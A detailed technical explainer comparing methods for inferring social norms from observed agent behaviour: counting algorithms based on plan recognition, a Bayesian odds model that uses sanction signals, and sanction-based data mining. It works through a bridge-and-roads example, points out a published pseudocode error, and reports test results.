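Algorithm 3 follows the same steps as Algorithm 1. If the agent performed a subtask or passed through a state, the algorithm adds one to the count for the matching obligation and one to the count against the matching prohibition. If an alternative plan contains something the agent's plan lacks, the algorithm adds one to the count for prohibiting it.

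Algorithm 2 then divides the count of evidence for each norm by the count of evidence against it, and accepts the norm if the ratio exceeds a threshold. Obligations and prohibitions have separate thresholds, and both must be positive. The algorithm accepts a norm with no evidence against it without dividing, although an obligation also needs at least one piece of evidence in its favour. Finally, if any $z$ is both obligatory and prohibited within the same task, the algorithm deletes both norms.

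In the ten trips, nine travellers avoided the bridge, which counts for the prohibition on B, and one used it, which counts against. The table gives all the prohibition counts.

| Place | For a prohibition | Against it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 9 | 1 | 9 |
| E | 6 | 4 | 1.5 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| H or M | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The violation no longer prevents the norm from being inferred. B has by far the highest ratio, and any threshold from 1.5 to just under 9 would select only B.

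The difficulty lies in choosing the threshold, and Oren and Meneguzzi do not recommend a value. They add that an additive rule would also work in place of the ratio. Cranefield and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 when they tested the method in 2016. On the ten trips, that threshold flags all three roads as prohibited.

A threshold of 0.5 accepts a prohibition even when the evidence against it is nearly twice the evidence for it. On this map, a place is judged prohibited unless at least two thirds of travellers visit it. When travellers can choose between two lawful roads, neither is likely to attract that many.

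### A missing line in the published pseudocode

The obligation counts are harder to work out, because the published version of Algorithm 3 contains two errors.

One error in the pseudocode is minor. When an alternative plan visits a state that the agent did not, the pseudocode reads the counter for prohibiting that state within the task, but writes the updated value to the counter for a different norm, one with a state as its context, which the notation does not allow. The surrounding lines make the intended counter clear, and the prohibition counts above use it. The counts for the legs of each road are unaffected because the lines that deal with subtasks are correct.

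The other error changes the results. The text describes the second counter as the number of times an obligation appears not to be valid, and Algorithm 2 tests the ratio of the two counts. But Algorithm 3 never raises the second counter above zero for any obligation, so every obligation that anybody has met even once passes the test, whatever the threshold.

The natural repair is to add a line beside the one that counts in favour of a prohibition. Whenever an alternative plan visits a place that the agent did not, the new line should add one to the count against an obligation to visit that place, because the agent did without it.

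| Place | Obligation counts as published | Obligation counts after the repair | Ratio after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 for, 0 against | 1 for, 9 against | 0.11 |
| E | 4 for, 0 against | 4 for, 6 against | 0.67 |
| C | 5 for, 0 against | 5 for, 5 against | 1 |
| H or M | 10 for, 0 against | 10 for, 0 against | passes without division |

With both thresholds at 0.5, the two versions give different answers once the final step has deleted the contradictory pairs.

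| Version | Obligations that pass | Prohibitions that pass | Norms left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | H, B, C, E, M | B, C, E | obligations to visit H and M |
| After the repair | H, C, E, M | B, C, E | prohibition on B; obligations to visit H and M |

One person has used the bridge, so the published version produces a potential obligation to use it. The final step deletes both this obligation and the prohibition because they contradict each other. The same happens to any prohibition that anybody has ever broken, at any threshold. The published pair of algorithms was meant to tolerate violations, but for prohibitions it is no more tolerant than Algorithm 1. An obligation such as tipping can survive a violation, but only because the pseudocode never counts anything against an obligation, which means false obligations can survive too.

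A stricter prohibition threshold of 2 makes the published version worse. The algorithm then flags only the bridge, and its final step deletes that prohibition as before. No prohibition cancels the obligations to visit C and E, so the algorithm returns obligations to visit H, C, E and M, although no plan in the library visits all four.

After the repair, the final step helps. The threshold wrongly flags C and E as prohibited, but both also pass as obligations, so the contradictions cancel out. This leaves the prohibition on B and the same two unavoidable obligations that Algorithm 1 returned.

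The missing line may not be just a slip. In their discussion, Oren and Meneguzzi remark that the number of potential obligations will increase with the total number of steps in the plans the algorithm processes. This describes Algorithm 3 as published, where each new place that someone visits becomes a new obligation, but not Algorithm 1, where the set can only shrink.

### How far the repair can be trusted

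The repaired version gets the right answer on the ten trips partly by luck. The repair makes the obligation counts the mirror image of the prohibition counts, so if a prohibition has ratio $r$, the matching obligation has ratio $1/r$. With both thresholds at 0.5, the prohibition passes if $r > 0.5$ and the obligation passes if $r < 2$. If $r$ is between these values, both pass and the final step deletes both. A prohibition therefore survives only if $r$ is at least 2, which on this map means that no more than a third of travellers visited the place.

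If one of the four travellers who went via E had gone via C instead, there would be six trips via C, three via E and one via B. The count for prohibiting E would be 7 to 3, a ratio of 2.33, and the algorithm would infer that the east road is prohibited, although it is lawful.

The result can be even worse when the map has no norms. If twelve people travel from H to M and four take each of the three roads, eight people avoid each road and four use it. The ratio in favour of a prohibition is exactly 2 for every road, so all three prohibitions survive, and a newcomer who believed them could not travel to M.

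Raising the threshold would help here, but no fixed value works everywhere, because the ratio depends on the number of alternatives. If $k$ roads are equally popular and no norm applies, each road has a ratio of $k-1$. On a map with ten such roads, each would have a ratio of 9, the same as the forbidden bridge.

Algorithm 3 adds a further distortion by raising the counter once for every alternative plan that contains the place, rather than once per trip. Suppose the east road forked after E into two equally good ways to M. Each of the six travellers who avoided E would then have passed up two plans that go through it, so the count for prohibiting E would be 12 to 4 instead of 6 to 4. The ratio would double from 1.5 to 3, and the east road would again be flagged, although no traveller had behaved differently. Algorithm 1 does not have this problem, because adding the same prohibition to a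 set twice has no effect.

Finally, both methods give odd results for tasks that nobody has yet carried out. Algorithm 1 starts with every possible obligation and removes one only when somebody performs the relevant task without meeting it. Until then, it lists an obligation to visit every place on the map. In Algorithm 2, as Oren and Meneguzzi note, a prohibition needs no evidence for it if there is none against it. If nobody has yet made the journey from H to E, every place on that journey counts as prohibited, including E. To a newcomer, such entries should mean only "not yet ruled out". For Algorithm 2, the simplest fix would be to require at least one piece of evidence for a prohibition, as the algorithm already does for an obligation.

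### The evidence from trials

Oren and Meneguzzi's own evidence is thin, consisting only of an unpublished trial on a road network. Every driver obeyed every norm, and the observer inferred many false obligations after only a few runs. The network had multi-lane roads, and some of its norms governed behaviour, such as a ban on left turns. They do not report how many runs the observer needed, how many errors it made or how large the network was.

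The trial also used a simpler method than the one they published, with norms that applied to whole journeys and had no contexts. They acknowledge that this limits what the trial can show about the published algorithms. They report no trial of the counting version.

Lazzarin describes a simpler version from an unpublished extended abstract by the same two researchers. This version compares the detected plan with the alternatives, as Algorithm 1 does, but keeps a single list of places for all journeys. The abstract's only stated result was that the false positives "vanished" as the number of observed runs grew.

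That result is unlikely to carry over in full to the published version. Without contexts, a trip from H to M and a trip from C to E count towards the same list. The second trip does not visit M, so the false obligation to visit M disappears. With contexts, the observer compares trips from H to M only with one another. They all end at M, so the false obligation is never removed. Contexts prevent the fisherman on the bridge from removing a prohibition that applies only to through traffic, but they also exclude any evidence that could show that the unavoidable steps of a journey are not obligatory.

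Lazzarin's own experiment does have figures, though it tested only prohibitions. He built a network of 16 junctions joined by 30 one-way roads and had the program prohibit five roads at random. Three simulated drivers, who always obeyed the prohibitions, then made trips between random places while the observer recorded their moves. He ran 40 tests of at least 400 moves each, with new prohibitions each time.

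When the observer saw every move, it found nearly all of the five prohibited roads in every test. It never cleared a prohibited road by mistake, as expected when no driver breaks a norm and the recogniser makes no errors. It wrongly flagged at most two lawful roads in any test, and typically none. These were almost always the same few roads, which experienced drivers had no reason to use.

His observer generated only one shortest route between the same two points, ignoring the prohibitions, rather than every alternative plan. It treated any unused road on that route as possibly prohibited. This probably helps to explain the low number of false alarms, since the observer never suspected a road that lies on no shortest route. For the same reason, it would miss a prohibition on such a road.

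The experiment supports the basic idea under the conditions that suit it best, with perfect recognition, full compliance and plenty of trips. The idea still appears in the literature. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* surveys ways to detect prohibitions that nobody enforces, and lists avoidance in the execution of plans alongside rare patterns of behaviour and cues in what agents say to one another.

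### Errors that the method accepts

Oren and Meneguzzi acknowledge several kinds of mistake. Some occur when agents avoid something for reasons unrelated to norms, such as a road that costs more to use. Others would occur even if all roads cost the same.

A prohibition can make other places unreachable, and the algorithm then reports those places as prohibited too. In the paper's example, an agent moves on a grid where the squares (0,1) and (1,1) are prohibited, and the corner square (0,0) can be reached only through them. No agent that obeys the norms enters the corner, so the algorithm lists it as prohibited. The paper describes this as harmless in practice, because an agent that obeys the real norms could not get there anyway.

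This is right as long as the real norms stay the same. Suppose travellers can reach a lookout tower only from the bridge, and the plan library includes the route H, B, tower, M. The observer would list both the bridge and the tower. If the town then lifted its ban on the bridge, Algorithm 1 would remove the bridge from the list when the first traveller crossed it. The tower would stay on the list until somebody visited it, so a newcomer would keep avoiding it even though it was never off limits.

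The method also omits contrary-to-duty obligations, which are duties that arise only after a violation, such as a duty to pay compensation for breaking a rule. The context of such a norm is that a rule has been broken, but in this notation a context can only be a task. Oren and Meneguzzi are working on a richer notation that would include such conditions.

The omission can also mislead the observer. Suppose that anyone who crosses the bridge on the way to M must stop at the warden's office and pay a fine, and that the plan library includes this route. In the ten trips, the one traveller who used the bridge stops at the office and the other nine do not. The counting algorithms would therefore get the same figures for the office as for the bridge, 9 to 1 in favour of a prohibition. After the repair, the observer would conclude that travellers must keep away from the office, and a newcomer who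 crossed the bridge by mistake would then avoid paying the fine.

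## Weighing plans and sanctions together with Bayes' rule

The counting algorithms depend on a threshold, and no fixed threshold suits every map. They also ignore punishment, such as someone shouting at the traveller on the bridge. In their 2016 paper, Cranefield and colleagues replace the counts with probabilities and use both plans and punishments as evidence. For each candidate norm, the observer compares the probability of a trip if the norm existed with its probability if there were no norms.

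The observer first needs the agents' possible plans, a list of candidate norms, a model of how agents choose between plans, and a few rates, such as how often a violation is punished. Each observation is a path through a graph, in this case a map of places and roads, with a mark wherever somebody gave a sanction signal. If a bystander shouted as the tenth traveller reached the bridge, the observer would record H, B, !, M.

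### Six types of norm

The candidates come in six types. In the table, $n$ is the place the norm is about and $x$ is a place that triggers it.

| Norm | What it requires | Example | Where a violation occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| eventually($n$) | The trip includes $n$ | eventually(C) | At the end of the trip |
| never($n$) | The trip does not include $n$ | never(B) | On reaching $n$ |
| next($x$, $n$) | The place straight after $x$ is $n$ | next(H, C) | At the place after $x$ |
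| not next($x$, $n$) | The place straight after $x$ is not $n$ | not next(H, B) | At the place after $x$ |
| eventually($x$, $n$) | The trip reaches $n$ at some point after $x$ | eventually(H, C) | At the end of the trip |
| never($x$, $n$) | The trip does not reach $n$ at any point after $x$ | never(H, B) | On reaching $n$ |

The traveller can violate an "eventually" norm only at the end, because until then they could still comply. The location of each violation matters because the observer compares it with the location of the shout.

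None of the six types has a task as its context, so the observer cannot state the true rule, $F_{travel(H,M)}\,at(B)$, exactly. The nearest candidate, never(B), also forbids going to the bridge to fish. Fishing trips would count against it, whereas Oren and Meneguzzi's contexts separate them from travel from H to M. All ten trips in the example go from H to M, so this difference does not matter there.

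### Why odds instead of probabilities

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a norm $N$ after an observation $D$:

$P(N \mid D) = \dfrac{P(N)\,P(D \mid N)}{P(D)}$

To calculate $P(D)$, the observer would need a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. A list of norms doesn't meet this condition, because a society can have several norms at once, and two norms can forbid exactly the same trips.

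Cranefield and colleagues avoid the problem by comparing each norm with a single rival, the hypothesis $\varnothing$ that there are no norms. The odds of $N$ are its probability divided by the probability of $\varnothing$, and $P(D)$ cancels out:

$O(N \mid D) = O(N) \times \dfrac{P(D \mid N)}{P(D \mid \varnothing)}$

Odds above 1 mean that the norm is more probable than no norm. Each new observation multiplies the odds by another ratio.

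The observer also needs starting odds for each candidate norm. The researchers give every candidate the same odds, 0.5 in their experiments. The value doesn't affect how the candidates rank, but it does affect which of them end up with odds above 1, meaning they are more probable than no norm. An observer can adopt only those norms, or it can cautiously adopt a fixed number of the highest-ranked norms, even if some have odds below 1. The researchers used the cautious strategy in their tests.

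### The probability of the route

In the model, an agent lists every plan for its goal, then decides whether to follow the norm. With probability $p_{comp}$, the compliance rate, it discards the plans that break the norm and picks at random from the rest. Otherwise it picks at random from all the plans. The researchers offer this as a simple way to calculate probabilities and do not claim that real agents decide like this.

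Let $L$ be the set of plans for the goal, $L_N$ the plans in it that do not break norm $N$, and $L^o$ the plans that contain the observed path $o$. Let $W$ be the total weight of a set of plans. Then

$P_{plans}(o \mid N) = p_{comp}\,\dfrac{W(L_N \cap L^o)}{W(L_N)} + (1-p_{comp})\,\dfrac{W(L^o)}{W(L)}$

The first term covers agents who respect the norm and the second covers those who ignore it. If there is no norm, the expression reduces to $W(L^o)/W(L)$. The weights can make some plans more popular than others, but the paper's examples use equal weights.

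An agent who ignores the norm may still obey it by accident. With a compliance rate of 0.99, one traveller in a hundred ignores the rule about the bridge, but only a third of those take the bridge, so about one traveller in 300 breaks the rule.

With equal weights, the formula simplifies. Suppose there are $k$ plans for the goal and the norm rules out $v$ of them. A complete trip that obeys the norm multiplies its odds by

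$1 + p_{comp}\,\dfrac{v}{k-v}$

and a trip that breaks it multiplies them by $1-p_{comp}$. Avoidance is therefore stronger evidence when the norm rules out a larger share of the plans. If the norm rules out none of the plans, every trip multiplies the odds by 1.

This deals with the false obligation to arrive at M, which the earlier algorithms could never remove. Every plan from H to M satisfies eventually(M), so the obligation's odds stay at 0.5 however many people make the trip, and the observer correctly learns nothing about it.

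The formula also handles incomplete sightings, as long as the observer knows the goal. An agent seen only when it arrives at M could have taken any of the three roads, so the sighting doesn't change the odds of never(B). If the library contains no plan for the inferred goal, the observer skips this calculation and uses only the signals. If plans exist but all of them break the norm, the first term becomes 0, because the method assumes that a law-abiding agent would have given up the goal.

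### The probability of the reaction

The observer cannot tell whether a signal is a response to a violation or a stray punishment unrelated to any norm. Cranefield and colleagues call the latter a punishment signal in their 2015 abstract.

The model uses three rates. $p_{obs}$ is the probability that somebody sees a violation, $p_{sanc}$ is the probability that a violation somebody has seen draws a sanction, and $p_{pun}$ is the probability of a stray punishment at any step. These give four probabilities for each step of the trip:

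| | Signal | No signal |
|---|---|---|
| The step breaks the norm | $p_{pun} + (1-p_{pun})\,p_{obs}\,p_{sanc}$ | $(1-p_{pun})(1-p_{obs}\,p_{sanc})$ |
| The step does not break the norm | $p_{pun}$ | $1-p_{pun}$ |

The observer multiplies the probabilities for all the steps, then divides by the same product calculated under "no norm", where every step uses the bottom row. Steps that do not break the candidate norm therefore cancel out, whether or not somebody shouted. For example, a shout at a traveller on the east road neither supports nor weakens never(B).

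The researchers set $p_{obs}$ and $p_{sanc}$ to 0.99 and $p_{pun}$ to 0.01. With these values, a violation produces a signal with probability $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.99 \times 0.99 \approx 0.980$, while a step that violates no norm produces one with probability 0.01. A signal at the point of violation therefore multiplies the odds by about 98, and the absence of a signal there multiplies them by $0.0197/0.99 \approx 0.02$.

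### The ten trips again

Here $k = 3$ and never(B) rules out one plan. With a compliance rate of 0.99, each trip that avoids the bridge multiplies the odds of never(B) by $1 + 0.99 \times 1/2 = 1.495$. The table lists the factor for every kind of evidence, with its natural logarithm in the last column. The observer can add these logarithms, as the researchers' program does, instead of multiplying the factors.

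| Observation | Factor | Change in log odds |
|---|---|---|
| A trip that avoids B | 1.495 | +0.40 |
| A trip via B | 0.01 | −4.61 |
| A signal as the traveller reaches B | 98.03 | +4.59 |
| No signal as the traveller reaches B | 0.0199 | −3.92 |

Nine lawful trips raise the odds in favour of the norm from 0.5 to $0.5 \times 1.495^9 \approx 18.7$. The bridge trip cuts them to about 0.19. If a bystander shouted on the bridge, the final odds are about 18.3. If the observer was watching for a reaction and nobody shouted, they are about 0.004, or roughly 270 to 1 against.

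Bayes' rule puts the evidence from avoidance, violation and punishment on one scale. A violation cancels the evidence of about eleven and a half lawful trips, and an unpunished violation cancels about 21. The observer can therefore regain confidence in a prohibition after a violation by watching more lawful trips, whereas Algorithm 1 never restores a prohibition once somebody has broken it. If the compliance rate is exactly 1, a violation multiplies the odds by 0, and the observer can't restore the prohibition either.

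The violation multiplies the odds by 0.01 and the shout multiplies them by 98.03, so together they leave the odds almost unchanged ($0.01 \times 98.03 \approx 0.98$). The tenth trip is about equally improbable with or without the norm, because it requires either a traveller who ignores the norm, as one in a hundred do, or a stray punishment, which happens once in a hundred steps. The final odds of 18.3 therefore come almost entirely from the nine travellers who complied with the norm.

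The same calculation ranks the other candidates:

| Candidate | Trips that obey it | Odds from routes alone | Odds with the shout at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| never(B) | 9 | 0.19 | 18.3 |
| eventually(M) | 10 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| never(E) | 6 | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $9 \times 10^{-15}$ |
| eventually(C) | 5 | $1 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-17}$ |
| never(C) | 5 | $4 \times 10^{-10}$ | $1 \times 10^{-18}$ |

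The "no norm" hypothesis already predicts how often travellers would avoid each road by chance, so no threshold needs adjusting to the map. On the map without norms, the counting method inferred prohibitions on all three roads, but the twelve travellers' routes alone leave each prohibition with odds of about $10^{-7}$. With ten equally popular roads and one trip on each, the odds of each prohibition are about 0.013.

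The method can still favour the wrong norm early on. After a single trip via C, eventually(C) has the highest odds, at about 1.5. One trip via E then cuts those odds to 0.015, while the odds of never(B) rise to 1.1.

Li and colleagues found in NormGym that current language models, by contrast, learn little from watching others, and least of all from lawful behaviour. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that agents must keep a certain distance from members of other groups. It kept this belief through 173 unpenalised moves by other agents that would have broken such a rule, and changed its mind only when it received a penalty itself. With the 2016 values, seeing two such moves go unpenalised would cut the odds of that rule by a factor of about 2,500. Human participants said they relied mainly on watching others, or on both that and their own mistakes.

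### Rates the observer must know

The result on the ten trips depends on the compliance rate, which the observer has to supply. The rows of this table differ only in that rate and the result it gives.

| Compliance rate | Routes alone | With the shout at B | Nobody shouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.19 | 18.3 | 0.004 |
| 0.9 | 1.42 | 139 | 0.03 |
| 0.7 | 2.23 | 219 | 0.04 |

At a rate of 0.9, a lawful trip multiplies the odds of the norm by slightly less, 1.45, but the violation divides them by only 10 instead of 100, so the routes alone slightly favour the norm. The rate that fits the ten trips best is 0.7, since 30% of travellers would then ignore the norm and a third of those would take the bridge, which gives one bridge trip in ten. Even at that rate, the routes alone give odds of only about 2 to 1, so ten trips without any reactions remain weak evidence.

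Instead of choosing a compliance rate, the observer could average over all possible rates. If every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the odds are about 1.5 from routes alone and about 143 with the shout. The 2016 model does not average over rates. In *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (2021), Cranefield and Dhiman also assumed that the observer knows the rate or has estimated it accurately.

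The rate of stray punishment matters just as much. If one step in ten drew a shout for no good reason, the signal on the bridge would multiply the odds by about 10 instead of 98, and the final odds at a compliance rate of 0.99 would fall from 18.3 to about 1.8. The method also uses the same rates for the whole society. Cranefield and colleagues suggest that information about trust could refine them, for example by giving less weight to someone who often punishes agents known to be trustworthy. Silence after a violation is stronger evidence against a norm when people enforce it more reliably, and under the paper's values they almost always do.

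Another option is to estimate the rates from the data. Murali, Patnaik and Cranefield (2020), in *Mining International Political Norms from the GDELT Database*, did this with a year of dealings between governments, taken from a database of events that software extracts from news reports. In 513,906 sequences of related events, they counted how often countries complied with each of 1,640 candidate norms and how often violations drew a response such as disapproval or reduced relations.

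Travellers obeyed never(B) on nine of the ten trips, but the best-fitting compliance rate is only 0.7, because some travellers who ignore the norm avoid the bridge by chance. Murali and colleagues define compliance by what a country did, not by whether it decided to respect the norm, so their rates are not interchangeable with those of the 2016 model.

The researchers also had no plan library for diplomacy, so they estimated what countries would do without norms by training a statistical model to predict each event from the events before it. 173 candidate norms ended up more probable than no norm. The highest-ranked was an obligation to consult the other country. It fitted the data better than the purely statistical model, and no such improvement appeared in any of the 58 artificial datasets they generated without norms.

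That is good evidence of a regularity in how governments behave, but weaker evidence of a norm. Countries met the supposed obligation in only 22.5% of cases, and only about 1% of the violations drew a sanction. Murali and colleagues argue that the sanctions are a reason to treat their results as norms, but they want social scientists to check the results.

### Norms that no observation can tell apart

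On the ten trips, never(B) is tied with several other candidates. Two of them, not next(H, B) and never(H, B), rule out the same plan as never(B) and place the violation at the same point, on arrival at the bridge. Whatever the observer sees on a trip from H to M is equally probable under all three norms, so each such trip changes their odds by the same factor.

This also shows why the researchers do not use probabilities. If the observer compared each of these three norms only with "no norm", odds of 18.3 would give each one a probability of about 0.95, and the three probabilities would add up to about 2.8.

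Other candidate norms rule out the same plan but are violated later. For example, the traveller breaks the norm not next(B, M) only on arriving at M. The routes do not distinguish this norm from never(B), but the timing of the shout does. A shout on the bridge gives never(B) odds of 18.3 and not next(B, M) odds of 0.004.

Trips that start elsewhere can also help. Suppose somebody who lives at B travels to M and nobody objects. That trip breaks never(B), and no lawful plan was available, so the odds of never(B) fall by a factor of about 5,000. The odds of not next(H, B) and never(H, B) do not change, because the traveller did not pass through H.

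No observation on this map can break the tie between those last two. If the roads run only from H towards M, the only way to reach B from H is to go there directly, so "not straight after H" and "not at any point after H" forbid the same trips. If the town built a road from C to B, the trip H, C, B, M would break only "not at any point after H".

Unequal starting probabilities could break the tie, but the 2016 observer gives every candidate the same one. Cranefield and Dhiman give shorter and more general rules higher starting probabilities. In their robot-arm simulation, if the only green block in a task is square, a ban on putting green squares in one zone of the workspace has the same effect as a ban on putting any green block there. Their observer prefers the general version, which is a reasonable default but still a guess about how the rule applies to blocks that nobody has moved yet.

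Several different norms can be equally good answers, so Cranefield and colleagues score inferred norms by the behaviour they permit, not by their wording. Behavioural precision is the share of plans allowed by the inferred norms that also obey the true norms. Behavioural recall is the share of plans obeying the true norms that the inferred norms also allow.

On the original map, an observer who infers never(B) when the true rule is not next(H, B) scores 100% on both precision and recall. With the new road from C to B, precision would still be perfect, but recall would fall to two thirds because the observer would wrongly reject H, C, B, M. If the observer instead inferred not next(H, B) when the true rule was never(B), recall would be perfect and precision would be two thirds. A high score therefore means that an observer would behave well on the tasks tested, but it may not have learned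 the right rule.

### Punishment that comes late

The model assumes that a sanction comes immediately after the step that caused it, or not at all. Suppose the bystander who saw the traveller on the bridge catches up and shouts only at M. The observer records H, B, M, !, which looks like an unpunished violation of never(B), so the odds of never(B) fall to 0.004. The shout supports not next(B, M) instead, with odds of 18.3.

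The mistake is fairly harmless here, since a newcomer who adopts that rule still avoids the bridge on the way to M. However, the newcomer would think it could visit the bridge if it did not continue to M. If the punishment were a fine that arrived by post after the trip, the observer would see no signal and would conclude that there was probably no norm.

Cranefield and colleagues say that dropping this assumption would require a more complex calculation that considers which past violation each signal might be about. Murali and colleagues partly relax the assumption by accepting a sanction at any later point in the same sequence of events. The drawback is that any later expression of disapproval between the two countries can count as punishment for the violation, even if it was about something else.

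### One norm at a time

The observer compares each candidate norm only with "no norm" and doesn't consider combinations of norms. Suppose the town forbids both the bridge and the east road, and all ten travellers go via C. The true prohibitions never(B) and never(E) each reach odds of about 28, while the false obligation eventually(C) reaches about 28,000, even though the two prohibitions together explain the trips just as well. If the town then opened a fourth road, the observer would wrongly think that travellers still had to go via C.

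The researchers argue that finding the norms with the highest individual odds is still useful before deciding which combinations to consider. Murali and colleagues make a similar suggestion, but note that combinations would need a more complex model of behaviour.

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan tested a learner that, like the 2016 model, updated its belief in each norm as if that norm were the only one. The learner watched three experienced agents in a simulated world with apple trees and a river that needed cleaning, where five of 68 candidate norms were in force. After 300 steps, it had found 83% of the true norms on average, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were true.

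One cause was overlap between rules. When two rules differed only in how dirty the river had to be before they applied, much of the evidence for one also supported the other, and the learner often accepted both. An observer that considered norms jointly could avoid this, because once one rule accounted for the behaviour, there would be less reason to believe in the other, an effect statisticians call explaining away.

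Another cause was that the agents avoided some situations by accident. They cleaned the river so regularly that it never became more than 55% dirty, and the learner sometimes concluded that a rule forbade them to move when the river was dirtier than that. Considering norms jointly would not fix this, because the learner would also have to know that no agent had been in a position to break the supposed rule.

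## Data mining from sanctions, and how the methods compared in tests

The Bayesian observer weighs sanction signals alongside routes. An older method, by Savarimuthu and colleagues, relies almost entirely on the signals. It needs no plan library, list of candidate norms or estimate of how often agents comply. In their 2016 paper, Cranefield and colleagues tested their Bayesian method against this one and against Oren and Meneguzzi's. The Bayesian method won by a wide margin, though some of that margin comes from how they set up the test.

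### From a sanction to a candidate norm

Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues (2010), in *Norm Identification in Multi-agent Societies*, explain the method with the same kind of simulated park as in 2009, where agents walk about, eat and sometimes drop litter. To find out why some of them get scolded, a newcomer goes through five steps:

1. It keeps a history of recent events, for example the last 20.
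2. When it sees a sanction, it collects the last few events that involved the agent who gave the sanction and the agent who received it. The number of events it collects is the window size, which is three in the example.
3. It removes very common events from these collections.
4. It looks for single events and sequences that occur in at least a certain share of the collections. These become candidate norms.
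5. It asks a nearby agent whether each candidate is a norm, and adopts the ones that agent confirms.

The third step removes common events, whereas data mining usually discards rare ones. The observer drops an event if its share of all recorded events reaches a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 50% and walking makes up 75% of recorded events, the observer drops walking. The step removes common events because they are unlikely to provoke sanctions, but it would also remove a forbidden act if agents did it often enough. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* leaves out this step and relies only on the threshold in the fourth step.

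In the researchers' example, the newcomer has seen ten scoldings. Eating, littering and the sequence "eat, litter" each occur before all ten, the sequence "litter, eat" before five, and walking before four. With a threshold of 50%, the candidates are eating, littering and both sequences. With a threshold of 100%, only eating, littering and "eat, litter" remain. The method also considers repeated events, such as "litter, litter", because a society might tolerate one dropped wrapper but not two.

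No threshold can separate eating from littering in this record, because every agent who littered had also eaten. The procedure measures what share of scoldings came after eating, but not how often eating led to a scolding. If it also counted the agents who ate without littering and were not scolded, it would soon drop eating as a possible violation.

The newcomer therefore depends on the fifth step, asking another agent. In the 2013 paper, the researchers simulated a park with 50 agents who never littered, 46 who did, and four who punished littering. One observer's list had seven candidates at a threshold of 25%, five at 50% and three at 100%, so it still had to ask even at the strictest threshold. All the agents identified the norm within 91 rounds when they could ask only the four punishers, and within seven when they could ask anyone who already knew it. The other agent might lie, as the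 researchers acknowledge, but asking about one specific rule at least prevents it from inventing any rule it likes.

Finding obligations requires a different comparison. In the restaurant, the observer first finds a sequence that is common in punished visits, such as "pay, depart". It then searches unpunished visits for longer sequences that contain the first one, such as "pay, tip, depart". The extra event, tipping, becomes a candidate obligation. This version learns from unpunished behaviour, whereas the version for prohibitions uses it only for pruning.

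### The bridge without a plan library

If nobody shouts at the traveller on the bridge, the procedure has no sanction to start from and finds no candidate norms, however many trips it observes. An observer that had already inferred the ban on the bridge from an earlier shout would eventually delete it, because the 2013 version drops a norm when it finds no more sanctions.

Now suppose a bystander shouts as the tenth traveller reaches the bridge, and each place a traveller visits counts as an event. The observer collects the two events before the shout, H and B. There is only one collection, so H, B and the sequence "H, B" each occur in 100% of collections, and all three become candidates at any threshold. Banning B or the sequence "H, B" would keep the newcomer off the bridge, but banning H would stop it from setting out at all.

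Pruning could remove H, depending on the threshold. The record of the ten trips has 31 events: ten visits each to H and M, five to C, four to E, one to B, and the shout. H makes up 32% of them, so a threshold of 50% keeps it and one of 30% removes it. The nine lawful trips affect the result only through pruning. The Bayesian observer learns much more about H from them, because the odds of never(H) fall by a factor of about 5,000 each time a traveller sets out from H and nobody reacts.

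An earlier version of the method, which Savarimuthu and colleagues published in 2009, would not have flagged H because, for single events, it counted only the one immediately before the sanction, which here is B. This works well when sanctions are immediate but fails when the bystander takes a while to react.

The later versions do worse after a second shout. Suppose a bad-tempered bystander also shouted at one of the travellers on the east road. The observer now has two collections, one with H and E and one with H and B. H occurs in both, while B and E occur in one each. If the threshold is above 50%, the only remaining candidate is the ban on H, which is certainly wrong. If it is 50% or lower, there are five candidates, including bans on H, B and E. The same would happen if the shout on the east road were a response to a second genuine norm. An honest neighbour could resolve this, but without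 one the newcomer would have no usable list.

### The 2016 test

Cranefield and colleagues ran their test on a random graph of 35 nodes with seven norms, which governed movement between nodes, as on the road map. A simulated agent made trips through the graph, and each observer saw 20 of them, along with any sanction signals. The researchers measured the behavioural precision and recall of the inferred norms after 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 trips. They report averaging the results over 50 runs of each experiment.

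The Bayesian observer adopted a fixed number of top-ranked norms, which was 18 according to the results. The tests used the counting version of Oren and Meneguzzi's method, with a threshold of 0.5. The next table gives the results when the simulated agent ignored the norms on 1% of its trips, with standard deviations in brackets.

| Method | Trips seen | Norms inferred | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
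|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian | 1 | 18.0 | 62.6 (27.5) | 43.2 (28.1) |
| Bayesian | 5 | 18.0 | 59.6 (15.9) | 86.3 (12.8) |
| Bayesian | 20 | 18.0 | 64.8 (12.2) | 95.5 (7.2) |
| Data mining | 1 | 7.9 | 60.0 (49.0) | 9.6 (9.6) |
| Data mining | 5 | 10.6 | 25.0 (43.3) | 3.2 (5.9) |
| Data mining | 20 | 8.0 | 45.0 (49.7) | 5.2 (6.5) |
| Plan recognition | 1 | 30.0 | 60.0 (49.0) | 11.4 (10.5) |
| Plan recognition | 5 | 28.3 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |
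| Plan recognition | 20 | 27.0 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) |

The researchers repeated the test with higher values of what they call the probability of violation, up to 1. The name is misleading because this is the probability that an agent ignores the norms when it chooses a plan, and such an agent may still choose a lawful plan by chance. On the road map, only a third of travellers would cross the bridge at a probability of 1. Nobody would be avoiding it on purpose, so the observer could learn about the norm only from the signals.

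The paper's text gives the lowest rate as 0.01%, but its results list a probability of 0.01, which matches the 1% in the set-up description. This table shows precision and recall after 20 trips at each rate.

| Probability of ignoring norms | Bayesian | Data mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 64.8 / 95.5 | 45.0 / 5.2 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.3 | 67.4 / 85.1 | 5.0 / 0.9 | 0 / 0 |
| 0.6 | 62.3 / 81.0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |
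| 1 | 56.8 / 74.2 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 |

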